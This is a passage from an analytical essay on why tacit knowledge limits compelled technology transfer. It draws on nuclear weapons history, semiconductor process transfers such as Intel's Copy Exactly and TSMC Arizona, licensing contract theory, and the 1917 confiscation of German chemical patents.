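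The two authors add the political conditions that states would have to keep control of fissile material and come to see their interests differently. If they did, the loss of skill might slow a rebuilding effort enough for intelligence agencies to detect it before it succeeded. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes up this broader form of the idea. For Ritchie, making disarmament hard to reverse means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that.

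### Skills that change without disappearing

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many specialities and changes over time instead of vanishing. If he is right, the knowledge does not depend on a single unbroken line of masters and apprentices. Explosives experts, metallurgists and programmers would carry on in other work, and weapons designers would adapt to whatever tools they had.

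Events since the United States stopped testing in 1992 support him. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, new experimental facilities and supercomputers helped the weapons laboratories recruit and train another generation of scientists. Senior managers there still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on expert judgement. Some of the older designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had worried that younger ones would trust their calculations too much once the veterans left. Without testing, it is hard to know whether the new generation's judgement is as good as the old one's. But the laboratories have stayed open throughout, so their experience does not show what would survive if nobody did the work for two generations.

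### Three newcomers and a design on paper

In the 1960s, Livermore's Nth Country Experiment tested how far public knowledge could take a beginner. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one. When they wanted to run a test, they sent a written description through an intermediary to anonymous weapon designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. By 1967 the physicists had a design that the laboratory judged workable.

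This is strong evidence against the idea that a first design requires people with ten years' training. It also suggests that secret files matter less than their owners suppose, since these three produced a design without them. But they worked only on paper, and the Soviet and British teams had struggled mostly with making things. None of their tests went wrong for practical reasons, because experts worked out each result for them. Experienced designers also answered any precise question they could frame, which is roughly the help an order to assist would provide.

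### Centrifuges built without help

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the broadest attack on the idea that know-how is scarce. Kemp studied the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic version, developed in the 1960s, without foreign assistance. The article's abstract refers to twenty countries, while Kemp speaks of 21 programmes in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, reviewing the article, counts 13 out of twenty that had no outside help.

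Kemp argues that these countries succeeded because centrifuge technology stayed the same while ordinary industry caught up. The tools the work required were state of the art in the 1950s and commonplace a few decades later. As with Grimbledon and the laser, a transfer saves less time when the recipient could have done the work quickly alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that findings about the 1940s may not hold for a later recipient. But centrifuges produce material, not weapons, and most of these countries never went on to build a weapon. Their success with centrifuges therefore does not show how hard building one would have been.

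Stolen plans may have slowed Pakistan's centrifuge program. A. Q. Khan took the plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, reports that Urenco had already abandoned the design and that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to use them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, against an average of two for simpler ones that countries developed themselves. Pakistan might have been slower than average anyway, so the four-year difference is only a rough measure of the delay. Still, a recipient that copies a complicated design can end up worse off than if it had built a simpler one it understood.

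### Recipients and delay

Kemp told MIT News that knowing how to run a research and development programme is one part that remains hard. He thought that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions had held back Libya and possibly Iraq. MacKenzie and Spinardi examined Iraq as a test of whether a state can use money to make up for a lack of skill. Iraq had ample money and computing power, and it bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but the programme it began in the mid-1970s had not succeeded by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 accounts for some of the delay, and a shortage of skilled staff accounts for more. Whether the main problem was skill or management, it lay with the recipient, and more documents from a holder would not have solved it.

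States that successfully built nuclear weapons mostly acquired the necessary tacit knowledge by training their own people. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that they almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of their programmes. In the early years they sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often for civil nuclear training. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These scientists returned with practical experience and already knew the organisation where they would use it.

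Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. This fits the record better than "uninvention" does and is compatible with Kemp's findings. None of the cases gives a reliable figure for the delay. Livermore's two and a half years come closest, because the laboratory had the files and the material, but that figure includes time spent trying untested designs.

Dennis considers the delay useful because it gives diplomats time to act. A government that ordered a transfer for its own use would want to shorten the delay. Britain's difficulties suggest that it could do so by demanding the experimental results as well as the drawings, and by making sure that the people it hired had, between them, worked on every part of the technology.

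## Moving a chip-making process between factories

A chip company that develops a manufacturing process in one factory usually has to move it to others. Yield, the share of chips that work, has often fallen after such a move. Concealment, a possible explanation in the laser study, is an unlikely cause here because the same company owns the files and employs the engineers at both factories.

### Why the full recipe is not enough

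Manufacturers build chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. They deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what they don't want, and repeat. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) reports that chips of the mid-1990s took more than a hundred steps, involving hundreds of separate operations. Recent designs take thousands of steps, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. The written recipe gives the machine settings for each step.

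The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land at random on the wafer and that a single defect ruins a chip. If *A* is the chip's area and *D* the average number of defects per unit of area, the yield is

*Y* = exp(−*A·D*)

With one defect for every ten square centimetres, the yield is about 90 per cent for a chip of one square centimetre and about 45 per cent for a chip of eight square centimetres, roughly the size of a large AI processor. These figures assume that defects are scattered at random. Real defects tend to cluster, which spoils fewer chips than random scatter would, but large chips still have lower yields.

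Small errors add up over a long process. Suppose a chip goes through 500 steps and each one leaves 99.9 per cent of chips unharmed. About 61 per cent survive all 500 (0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times). If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent survive. A recipient could do every step almost as well as the holder and still produce about a third fewer working chips. To find the problem at any one step, an engineer would have to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, which takes thousands of chips.

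The steps also affect one another. Appleyard and colleagues found that even familiar steps could give unexpected results when a factory combined them with new ones. They report that the development of many steps was based on "art and know-how rather than science", and that engineers could not easily reproduce these steps on different equipment.

Some process settings leave little room for error. In *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, a thesis based on work at Intel, Fong (1998) calculated how far a furnace's temperature could stray before a film's thickness changed by more than five per cent. The limit was about 7°C either way for one oxide film, but only 1.7°C for silicon deposited from a gas at 625°C. Machines also drift. In the first half of 1997, 59 of 1,548 furnace batches at Intel's development factory strayed outside their control limits. Only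 one missed its specification, and the cause was work on a gas line. Intel controlled these furnaces well, but a new owner would have to learn which warnings to act on.

When yield falls, engineers can estimate the total density of defects from the yield, but they can't tell from that total which of several hundred steps caused the defects. They run experiments to find out, but ordinary variation between wafers can hide the result. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined yield data from five factories and found high levels of such noise in all but the best of them.

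The recipe describes conditions that the receiving factory may not have. Terwiesch and Xu (2004) point out in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* that developers write it while working with small batches, highly trained staff and very good equipment. A production factory makes large volumes with an ordinary workforce, and its machines may not hold the tolerances in the recipe. Much of the early work in a new factory is closing the gap between what the recipe specifies and what the factory does.

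### Copy Exactly

In the mid-1980s Intel had about half a dozen large factories, each under a manager with almost complete control. The factories nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment and recipes. Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing and later chaired the company, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that moving a product from one factory to another was "next to impossible".

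At that time, a receiving factory could choose its own machines and methods as long as the finished wafers matched a list of electrical and physical measurements. Engineers saw the move as a chance to fix faults in the process. Yields fell at the new factory and took time to recover, a pattern that Fong says people called the "Intel U".

Around 1991 Intel began to require factories to match the inputs as well, under a policy called Copy Exactly. Intel develops a process on the same equipment it will use for mass production. The receiving factory then buys identical machines, even if better ones have come on the market. It copies the recipes, the building, and even the lengths and bends of the pipes. Barrett added the paint, the tiles and the air conditioning to that list. WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)* quotes an Intel paper that allowed exceptions only where copying was physically impossible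 or where a change offered an "overwhelming competitive benefit".

The receiving factory's engineers are not allowed to improve the process while they are getting it to work. Barrett said this drove many of them "nuts", because they wanted to adjust each machine to suit local conditions. He would not let his 21 senior managers decide the policy by vote, and told them he had 22 votes when one of them asked.

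Once yields are high and production is at full volume, engineers may propose changes, but every factory running the process must adopt them together. In Fong's time, a proposal went first to a team with at least one engineer from each site. If the change affected the wafers' surroundings, a second team examined the evidence on yield and reliability. A control board then approved the implementation plan. Intel reviewed more than 75 proposals a week.

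Fong himself took one proposal through the board, which was to have furnaces hold the next batch of wafers on an internal rack while processing the current batch. Intel had used these racks for two generations of technology, but a board member asked for evidence that wafers did not collect more dust there, and none of the earlier proposals contained any. The engineers ran an experiment and found no statistically significant difference. Somebody then worried that heat from the furnace might grow a film on the waiting wafers, so they tested for that too and found no growth.

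By adopting a policy of copying the whole factory, Intel acknowledged that its engineers did not know everything their process depended on. Some of their knowledge was what Collins calls unrecognised, so they could not have disclosed it if ordered to. If the bend in a pipe happens to matter, a copied factory has the same bend, even if nobody knows that it matters. A government that wanted a chip process would therefore do better to ask for equipment lists, building drawings and maintenance records along with the recipe, and to follow them without trying to improve on them. It would also need suppliers willing to sell it the same machines.

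Even Intel's written records were hard to find. The company archived every approved proposal, but Fong could not search them online and got copies from colleagues who happened to have kept them. He thought a search might have turned up an earlier dust test and saved a week. A recipient with the same archive but no colleagues to ask would have more trouble finding what it needed.

Terwiesch and Xu explain in a mathematical model why it can pay to forbid improvements. A factory's knowledge of its current process, *K*, grows with the effort *L* that it puts into learning and shrinks with the amount of change *C* that it makes to the recipe:

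d*K*/d*t* = *αL* − *βC*

Here *α* measures how easy the process is to learn, and *β* measures how badly a change disrupts what people have learned. The paper compares this disruption to a pianist moving to a harder piece and playing it badly at first. In the model, delaying changes can be the best policy even when the changes themselves cost nothing. This happens when a factory starts with little knowledge, learns slowly, and has to sell a short-lived product into fast-growing demand. Most recipients of a compelled transfer would meet at least the first condition.

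It is harder to say how well the policy worked. Terwiesch and Xu show that yields dropped when Intel moved its 1-micrometre process, the last before Copy Exactly, but not when it moved its 0.5-micrometre process. Gasser's *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998) blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting the output of the 1-micrometre process. But Gasser worked for Intel, and the Intel Foundation helped to pay for Terwiesch and Xu's research. Intel had also begun training the whole company in statistical control in the 1980s, which should have raised yields anyway. Most of its competitors knew about Copy Exactly and did not adopt it. An equipment supplier complained that the policy left Intel with some of the most outdated machines in the business.

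### What factories learn by producing

Better evidence comes from a University of California, Berkeley, project that compared chip factories around the world. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had a separate development factory, put it near the production factory, and used the same equipment in both. Some of what engineers learn during development applies only where they learned it, so it is lost when the process moves. These findings support the part of Copy Exactly that concerns equipment, but the study did not test whether matching the paint matters.

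Hatch and Mowery found that yields improved when engineers worked deliberately on the causes of failure, not simply because a factory had made more chips. Introducing a new process took those engineers away from older processes and slowed progress on them. A technology holder ordered to lend its best engineers to a recipient could expect the same slowdown in its own factories.

Appleyard and colleagues used the project's data to estimate what a poor start costs. They took eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and assumed that each wafer cost $1,000 to produce. That came to about $15 a chip before counting any failures. Poor yield made one early producer's chips cost almost $14 more each than the best producer's, and another process started so badly that the gap exceeded $1,400. The gaps narrowed somewhat but remained after three years. Companies lost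 even more by entering the market late, because prices fell so fast. A government that wanted chips for its own use would care less about falling prices than about having no chips.

Some of this learning reaches competitors without an order to transfer it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 companies' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost figures for individual companies, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition. On average, costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a company's experience doubled.

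Irwin and Klenow counted experience as a company's own past output plus a fraction of everyone else's. The fraction averaged 0.28 for companies in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones, a difference too small to mean much. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. But the rest of the world typically made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so in total each company learned more from others' production than from its own.

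These fractions come from a simplified version of the model, which Irwin and Klenow warn may exaggerate how much companies learned from one another. The fuller version's results were too imprecise to be much use. They also could not tell how the knowledge passed between companies. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to one another, and companies may have traded knowledge in joint ventures. Still, national borders seem to have made little difference, even in years when Americans complained that Japan kept its production methods to itself.

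Barrett recalled that Intel sent "airplane load after airplane load" of its people to tour Japanese factories in the mid-1980s. After about two years, the visitors concluded that the Japanese firms were doing nothing very sophisticated or secret, only applying engineering discipline and statistics more thoroughly than Intel did. Intel's own factories and engineers already gave it the absorptive capacity to use what it saw.

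Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. If the same holds for other chips, a government that seized a company's production know-how would have to use it quickly.

### Willing transfers in Arizona and Hokkaido

The best-known recent attempt to move a chip-making process between countries is the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and had strong reasons to make it succeed. It brought hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training and sent experienced staff to Arizona. In August 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. By then TSMC had delayed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 and said it could not find enough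 people with the skill to install the equipment.

The transfer succeeded. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that the first Arizona factory's yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable factories in Taiwan. By July 2026 the factory was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. (Names such as "4-nanometre" identify generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) It was supplying Apple alone with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026 and plans to begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips at the second in the latter half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC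 breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Taiwan had been making chips with the same family of processes since 2020, so Arizona started more than four years behind. Little of that gap was due to missing know-how. TSMC had to put up the building, and it has preferred to keep its newest processes in Taiwan. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) lists restoring lost technical expertise among the project's difficulties. The staffing figures better indicate what the transfer took. TSMC thought it needed to move about a thousand people, even with its own recipes, suppliers and money.

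Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, took on a harder task because it had no factory and no earlier generation of chips to build on. IBM had shown a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021 and agreed in December 2022 to develop the technology with Rapidus for mass production. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to work beside IBM's at a research centre in Albany, New York. In July 2025 it announced that its pilot line in Hokkaido had made working 2-nanometre transistors, and it planned to start mass production in 2027.

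Rapidus moved quickly for a new company, and working side by side with IBM in Albany probably helped. But IBM gave up its own chip factories in 2015, so it has never made 2-nanometre chips in volume. It can teach Rapidus how to make a working transistor, but Rapidus will have to learn for itself, in Hokkaido, how to keep the yield high over millions of chips.

### Engineers who changed employers

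TSMC and IBM wanted their recipients to succeed, but other companies have learned from holders that wanted them to fail, often by hiring their engineers. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had started mass production of its 14-nanometre chips, ahead of TSMC's equivalent. However, Samsung was already one of the world's largest chip makers and had shared process research with IBM for years. Liang may have saved Samsung some time, but the court case does not show how much.

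Samsung has also lost technology to a competitor. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten more people over a later generation of Samsung's DRAM. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand before leaving for CXMT.

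If the allegation is true, much of what that engineer carried was codified knowledge, written in a notebook to get it past Samsung's security. A disclosure order would have obtained the same steps in a better format. The engineer could add a sense of which steps were delicate and what to try when one failed. CXMT said in 2019 that it had also obtained more than ten million technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It had public money too, and could buy much of its equipment from the foreign companies that supplied Samsung. Because CXMT had all this help at once, nobody can say what the engineers alone contributed.

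The case of Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory company, comes closer to separating the effect of people from the effect of tools. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, hired engineers from the American company Micron and pleaded guilty in 2020 to possessing a Micron trade secret. Jinhua was acquitted in 2024. Jinhua had built a factory and had UMC's engineers to develop its process when the US government cut off its supply of American equipment in October 2018. UMC suspended its work on the project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed. The case shows that a recipient can have experienced people and still be unable to produce, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the tools, because Jinhua lost UMC's help and its equipment suppliers at almost the same time.

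China has since tried to use hired engineers to build a tool it cannot buy. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Export controls have kept them out of China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by early that year. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

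The former ASML engineers evidently knew enough to get a very difficult machine partly working, and the state supplied the money. According to Reuters, the main obstacle was the precision optics. ASML buys those from the German company Zeiss, so its engineers could know exactly what the mirrors had to do without knowing how to make them.

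## Why an unwilling company passes on less

TSMC wanted its Arizona factory to succeed and owned all the knowledge the factory needed, yet it thought it had to move about a thousand people there. A company ordered to transfer technology still has to bear that kind of cost, but for somebody else's benefit, often a competitor's.

### The cost of a willing transfer

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what companies spent on moving manufacturing technology between plants in different countries. He counted the value of the resources they used to complete a successful transfer, such as engineers' time and training, but not the fee for permission to use the technology. The figures usually quoted from the study's 26 projects are an average of 19 per cent of total project cost and a range of 2 to 59 per cent. Transfers tended to cost less when the company supplying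 the technology had already used it to start up other plants, and when the recipient had more manufacturing experience.

Companies pay more to finish a foreign plant sooner, and Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on 20 international projects to estimate how much more. The same percentage cut in time added more to the cost when nobody had used the technology commercially before. A government acting in an emergency would probably want new technology quickly, which would make the transfer especially expensive.

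The companies in Teece's sample had chosen to transfer their technology. Bearson and Roche (2025), in *Transferability MATTRs*, propose that a firm's decision to license an invention depends on how easily the knowledge in it moves between firms and on how much the invention matters to the firm's own business. If so, the technologies that a state has to compel companies to transfer are likely to be harder to move than the ones Teece studied, and their holders will be keener to keep them.

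### A property or a price

Since the cost of transfer varies so much, "tacit" may describe how much it would cost to write knowledge down, rather than a fixed property of the knowledge. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) take roughly this position in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They hold that people could write down most know-how, but don't because the writing would cost more than it returned. They add that a group may have learned its own manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. An outsider would see skilled people working without a manual and wrongly conclude that there had never been one.

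Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that this blurs the difference between knowing facts about the world and having the skill to do something. They argue that most useful knowledge is partly written and partly unwritten, and that it loses something when people write it down. They also reject the assumption that writing more down is always progress.

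The two sides predict different results if a state pays to have the knowledge recorded. Suppose it funds interviews, films of people at work, and new manuals, then gives each version to a fresh team that cannot contact the holder. If Cowan and colleagues are right, the time a team needs should keep falling as the budget grows, until the remaining gaps are too expensive to be worth closing. If Johnson and colleagues are right, that time should fall quickly while engineers are recording facts, then level off well above the holder's own time, because the remaining knowledge comes only with practice.

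Existing cases do not settle whether knowledge goes unwritten because writing it down takes too much work or because nobody can articulate it. The weapons designer who gave up on a textbook because the subject was "too dynamic" may have been put off by the constant revision it would have needed, or he may have been trying to write down a skill. The effort required also changes over time. *The Market for Technology* (Arora and Gambardella, 2010) argues that as industry relies more on science, instruments and software, engineers can express more of what they do in mathematics or code, so less of their knowledge is impossible to articulate.

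Neither prediction accounts for a company that wants the reader of its manual to fail. For an unwilling company, the cost of a good manual includes the profits it will lose to whoever uses it. A state that pays only for the writing does not cover those lost profits, so it may get a long manual that is of little use.

### How a licence can buy honest teaching

Companies that trade technology willingly face a milder form of the same problem. Permission to use a patent, by itself, makes up only a small part of the trade. Arora and Gambardella cite estimates that American technology licensing was worth $66 billion in 2002, with licences for patents alone accounting for about 12 per cent. The rest covered patents together with unpatented technology, know-how and technical services.

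A seller of know-how is tempted to skimp on teaching, because teaching is costly and an outsider can't easily tell whether it was done well. The buyer is tempted to withhold payment and claim that the teaching was poor. Arora (1995), in *Licensing Tacit Knowledge*, shows that a simple contract can deal with both temptations if it combines the know-how with a patent licence and staggers the payments. The buyer pays a first instalment and receives the licence, and the seller then teaches. Once the buyer knows whether it has learned anything, it either pays the second instalment or loses the licence. The seller can't take back what it taught, but the know-how is worth less to a buyer that has no right to use the invention.

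In an example with invented numbers, a licence alone is worth 40 to the recipient, and a licence with teaching is worth 100. Teaching costs the holder 15, plus another 20 in lost profit because it turns the recipient into a rival. For simplicity, the example assumes that teaching is worth nothing without the licence.

Suppose the contract sets the first instalment at 10 and the second at 80. The recipient will pay the 80 only if it has been taught, because the licence is worth 100 to it with the teaching and only 40 without. No judge has to decide how good the teaching was. The holder chooses to teach because this leaves it with 10 + 80 − 15 − 20 = 55, whereas keeping the first 10 and selling the bare permission for another 40 would leave it with at most 50.

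If *L* is the holder's loss from having a new rival, the second instalment *S* has to satisfy

55 + *L* ≤ *S* ≤ 100

The second instalment must be at least the 40 that the holder could have got for permission alone, plus 15 for teaching, plus *L*. It can be at most 100, which is what the licence is worth to a recipient that has learned to use it. The recipient also won't sign if the two instalments total more than 100. When *L* is 20, any second instalment from 75 to 100 works, but when *L* is above 45, none does.

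The holder will also teach only if the recipient would lose enough without the patent licence. If the recipient could earn 30 from the lessons without a licence, it would pay no more than 70 to keep it. With *L* at 20, the holder needs at least 75, so it would not teach.

### What a compulsory licence removes

Under what lawyers call a property rule, an owner can refuse to deal and hold out for a price. Under a liability rule, others may use the property without the owner's agreement if they pay an amount that a court or agency sets. A compulsory licence moves a patent from a property rule to a liability rule. Guan (2023), in *Property Rights and Involuntary Contracting*, examines forced dealings of this kind in patents, copyright and land.

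A compulsory licence can't be withdrawn if the recipient fails to pay the second instalment. Once the recipient has been taught, the technology is worth 100 to it whether or not it pays, so it has no reason to pay. The holder can foresee this and doesn't teach. Paying in advance doesn't help, since the holder can take the money and skimp on the teaching. Merges, in *A Transactional View of Property Rights*, counts flexible enforcement after signing as one of the two main things property rights add to contracts, and a compulsory licence gives up much of that flexibility.

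The table uses the same invented numbers to show which payments would lead the holder to teach. Under a compulsory licence, the recipient already has permission, so it will pay at most 60 extra for teaching.

| Holder's loss from a new rival | Voluntary licence: second instalment | Compulsory licence, if a court could check the teaching: extra fee | Compulsory licence, if no court could check it |
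|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 to 100 | 15 to 60 | None |
| 20 | 75 to 100 | 35 to 60 | None |
| 60 | None | None | None |

Compulsion still does better than a flat refusal, because the recipient gets permission worth 40, less whatever royalty the court sets, instead of nothing. But when *L* is 20, the voluntary deal leaves the two parties with a combined 65 after all costs, compared with 40 under the compulsory licence.

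A state may still have reason to pursue the transfer in the bottom row. When a rival enters, the holder loses profit partly because customers pay less, and the state may value the technology for reasons, such as defence, that the recipient's 100 leaves out. The state would have to add its own money, though.

Real contracts partly fit Arora's account. Arora's *Contracting for tacit knowledge* (1996) examined 144 licensing agreements signed by Indian firms. As the model predicts, the technology holder was more likely to provide training, quality control or help with setting up a research unit when the agreement also included a patent licence or the construction of a complete plant. However, a record of training does not show how hard the trainers tried, and a company keen on a deal might include everything anyway.

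Other evidence is less favourable. Arora and Gambardella describe a study which found that after countries strengthened their patent laws under American pressure, US multinationals sent more technology to their own affiliates there but no more to unaffiliated companies, the ones that should need a hostage most. *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* (Arora and Ceccagnoli, 2006) suggests a possible reason. Stronger patents make licensing safer, but they also make it more profitable for a company to use an invention itself. In the paper's American survey data, stronger patents increased licensing only among firms that lacked the means to manufacture.

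Besides a patent, the holder can use a special machine, or software without its source code, as a hostage, because it can stop supplying either if the recipient doesn't pay. A government might therefore get more teaching by leaving the holder with something the recipient needs than by taking everything at once. It could also make the compulsory licence lapse if the recipient refused to pay the second instalment, which would restore Arora's threat. But then a recipient that withheld payment because the holder taught badly would lose the technology that the government had issued the order to obtain. The holder would know that few governments would go through with that.

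### Why help is hard to check

An agency can compare the documents it receives with an index, and an independent engineer can compare the drawings with the machines in the holder's factory. A missing file leaves traces, such as references to it in other files.

The agency has no list against which to check the help an engineer gives. To prove that she held something back, as some of the laser builders did, it would have to show that she knew it, that she realised it mattered, and that an honest colleague would have mentioned it. Often the only people who could testify to this are the holder's employees. The recipient's failure proves little, because its staff may be weak, or the holder may have left out something it didn't know was important. Common-law courts have generally declined to order people to perform personal services, partly because a judge would have to supervise the quality of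 the work.

Arora's contract avoids this difficulty because the recipient only has to notice whether it has been taught, without having to prove it. Once a court has to decide, the recipient also has a reason to lie, because it can blame the holder for its own mistakes and ask for more help or a lower royalty.

The holder's account of its own know-how is just as hard to check. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna and Pfizer contended that other manufacturers could not make mRNA vaccines in industrial quantities even if countries stopped enforcing the patents. Vaccine developers said they could pass on the remaining knowledge only by working directly with manufacturers. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lee (2023), in *An Organizational Theory of International Technology Transfer*, agrees that weakening patents alone was unlikely to increase production, because the developers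 held both tacit knowledge and trade secrets. An agency could have forced the developers to disclose written secrets, but it would have needed its own vaccine engineers to know how much was still missing.

### Paying for results

If nobody can judge the help a company gives, a state can pay for the intended result instead, such as a given yield by a given date. Companies often tie payment to results too. Arora and Gambardella report royalties linked to performance in 72 per cent of 241 Spanish technology contracts and in nearly 83 per cent of contracts in a French study. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts*, Hegde (2014) examined 505 biomedical licences and found that the parties used royalties when the inventor's tacit knowledge mattered, which gave the inventor a stake in the outcome, and upfront fees when the developer's did, which left that stake with the developer.

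But a transfer needs effort from both the holder and the recipient. A royalty gives the recipient less reason to work, as sharecropping does for a farmer who must hand over half the harvest. In the example with *L* at 20, the holder needs at least 35 of the 60 that teaching adds, or 58 per cent, which leaves the recipient at most 42 per cent of the reward for its own work. Arora and Gambardella similarly argue that warranties on technology are rare because a buyer who is insured against failure has less reason to prevent it.

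A government can avoid this trade-off by paying the holder a bonus from public funds, so that the recipient keeps the whole gain. But the government then risks paying for success that the recipient achieved alone. The holder also must wait for its money, possibly for years, and trust that a later government will pay.

Every remedy can be smaller if the holder loses less from the transfer. Arora and Gambardella note that a licensee in a distant market does the licensor little harm. If the order restricted the recipient to defence uses and this reduced *L* to zero, the holder would need 15 of the 60, or 25 per cent. The restriction would be hardest to enforce on the recipient's engineers, who could take what they had learned to a commercial employer.

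### Borrowed staff and fines

An order can require the holder to send staff to work at the recipient's site, where the recipient sees them every day and can ask about problems as they arise. Lee argues that tacit knowledge and trade secrets move more easily within an organisation, or between closely linked ones, than between separate firms. But seconded staff expect to return to the holder, which will decide their promotions. The holder would also prefer to send the people it can best spare. The recipient could choose staff by name, if it knew whom to ask for. It could also offer the seconded staff permanent jobs, though that might leave nobody at the holder to answer later questions.

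A joint venture goes further by giving the holder part of the recipient's profits. Lee describes how China required foreign companies to form joint ventures with Chinese firms before entering certain markets, and argues that this transferred know-how the companies would otherwise have used their legal rights to protect. Those companies wanted access to the Chinese market, but a government has less to offer a domestic company that already sells in its market.

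Fines work when the breach is easy to prove. Insincere help is hard to prove, and the holder will compare the expected fine with the 35 it saves by not teaching. If a court could prove bad faith in one case out of ten, the fine would have to be at least 350, three and a half times what the technology is worth to the recipient. If courts also wrongly fined one honest helper in twenty, honesty would reduce the chance of a fine only from ten per cent to five, and the fine would have to double to 700. A smaller fine is enough to make a company deliver its files on time or send the engineers named in the order, because an inspector can check both.

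## What past seizures and compulsory licences delivered

When governments have taken technology from unwilling holders, the results have been uneven because each recipient got a different mix of permission, documents, machines and people. Two voluntary transfers are useful comparisons. Bell Laboratories taught other companies how to make transistors, and Boeing shared the technology for its main bomber with two competitors during the Second World War.

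### German patents without German chemists

Before the First World War, German companies led the world in synthetic dyes and drugs, and their American patents kept competitors out of the US market. In October 1917 Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents if doing so helped the war effort, and a week before the Armistice it confiscated the patents. Between 1919 and 1926 the Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms at low royalties.

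Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to find out whether such licences encourage or discourage inventors in the country that issues them. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena compared 336 chemical subclasses in which American firms had licensed at least one enemy patent with 6,912 related subclasses in which they had licensed none. If *A* is the average number of patents that American inventors received each year in a licensed subclass, and *B* the average in the others, the basic estimate of the effect is

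(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that raised chemical invention generally, such as tariffs or better scientific training. The full calculation also adjusts for patents by foreign inventors. The effect was 0.151 extra patents per subclass each year, about 24 per cent of the average of 0.619, or roughly 50 more patents a year across all 336 subclasses.

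American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields where invention was about to grow anyway. To check, Moser and Voena repeated the estimate using every enemy patent that the firms could have licensed, and the result held. They also ran the comparison for French inventors, who could not get these licences, and found no effect.

The benefit came slowly, with a small effect in patents granted from 1927 and the full effect only from about 1931. Since applications took two or three years to become patents, American inventive work in these fields must have grown most from about 1928, six to nine years after firms took out most of the licences.

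Omissions in the patents caused part of the delay. The German company BASF had described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures for making ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, but not the details of the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green, even though the company had bought help from a British dye maker in 1916.

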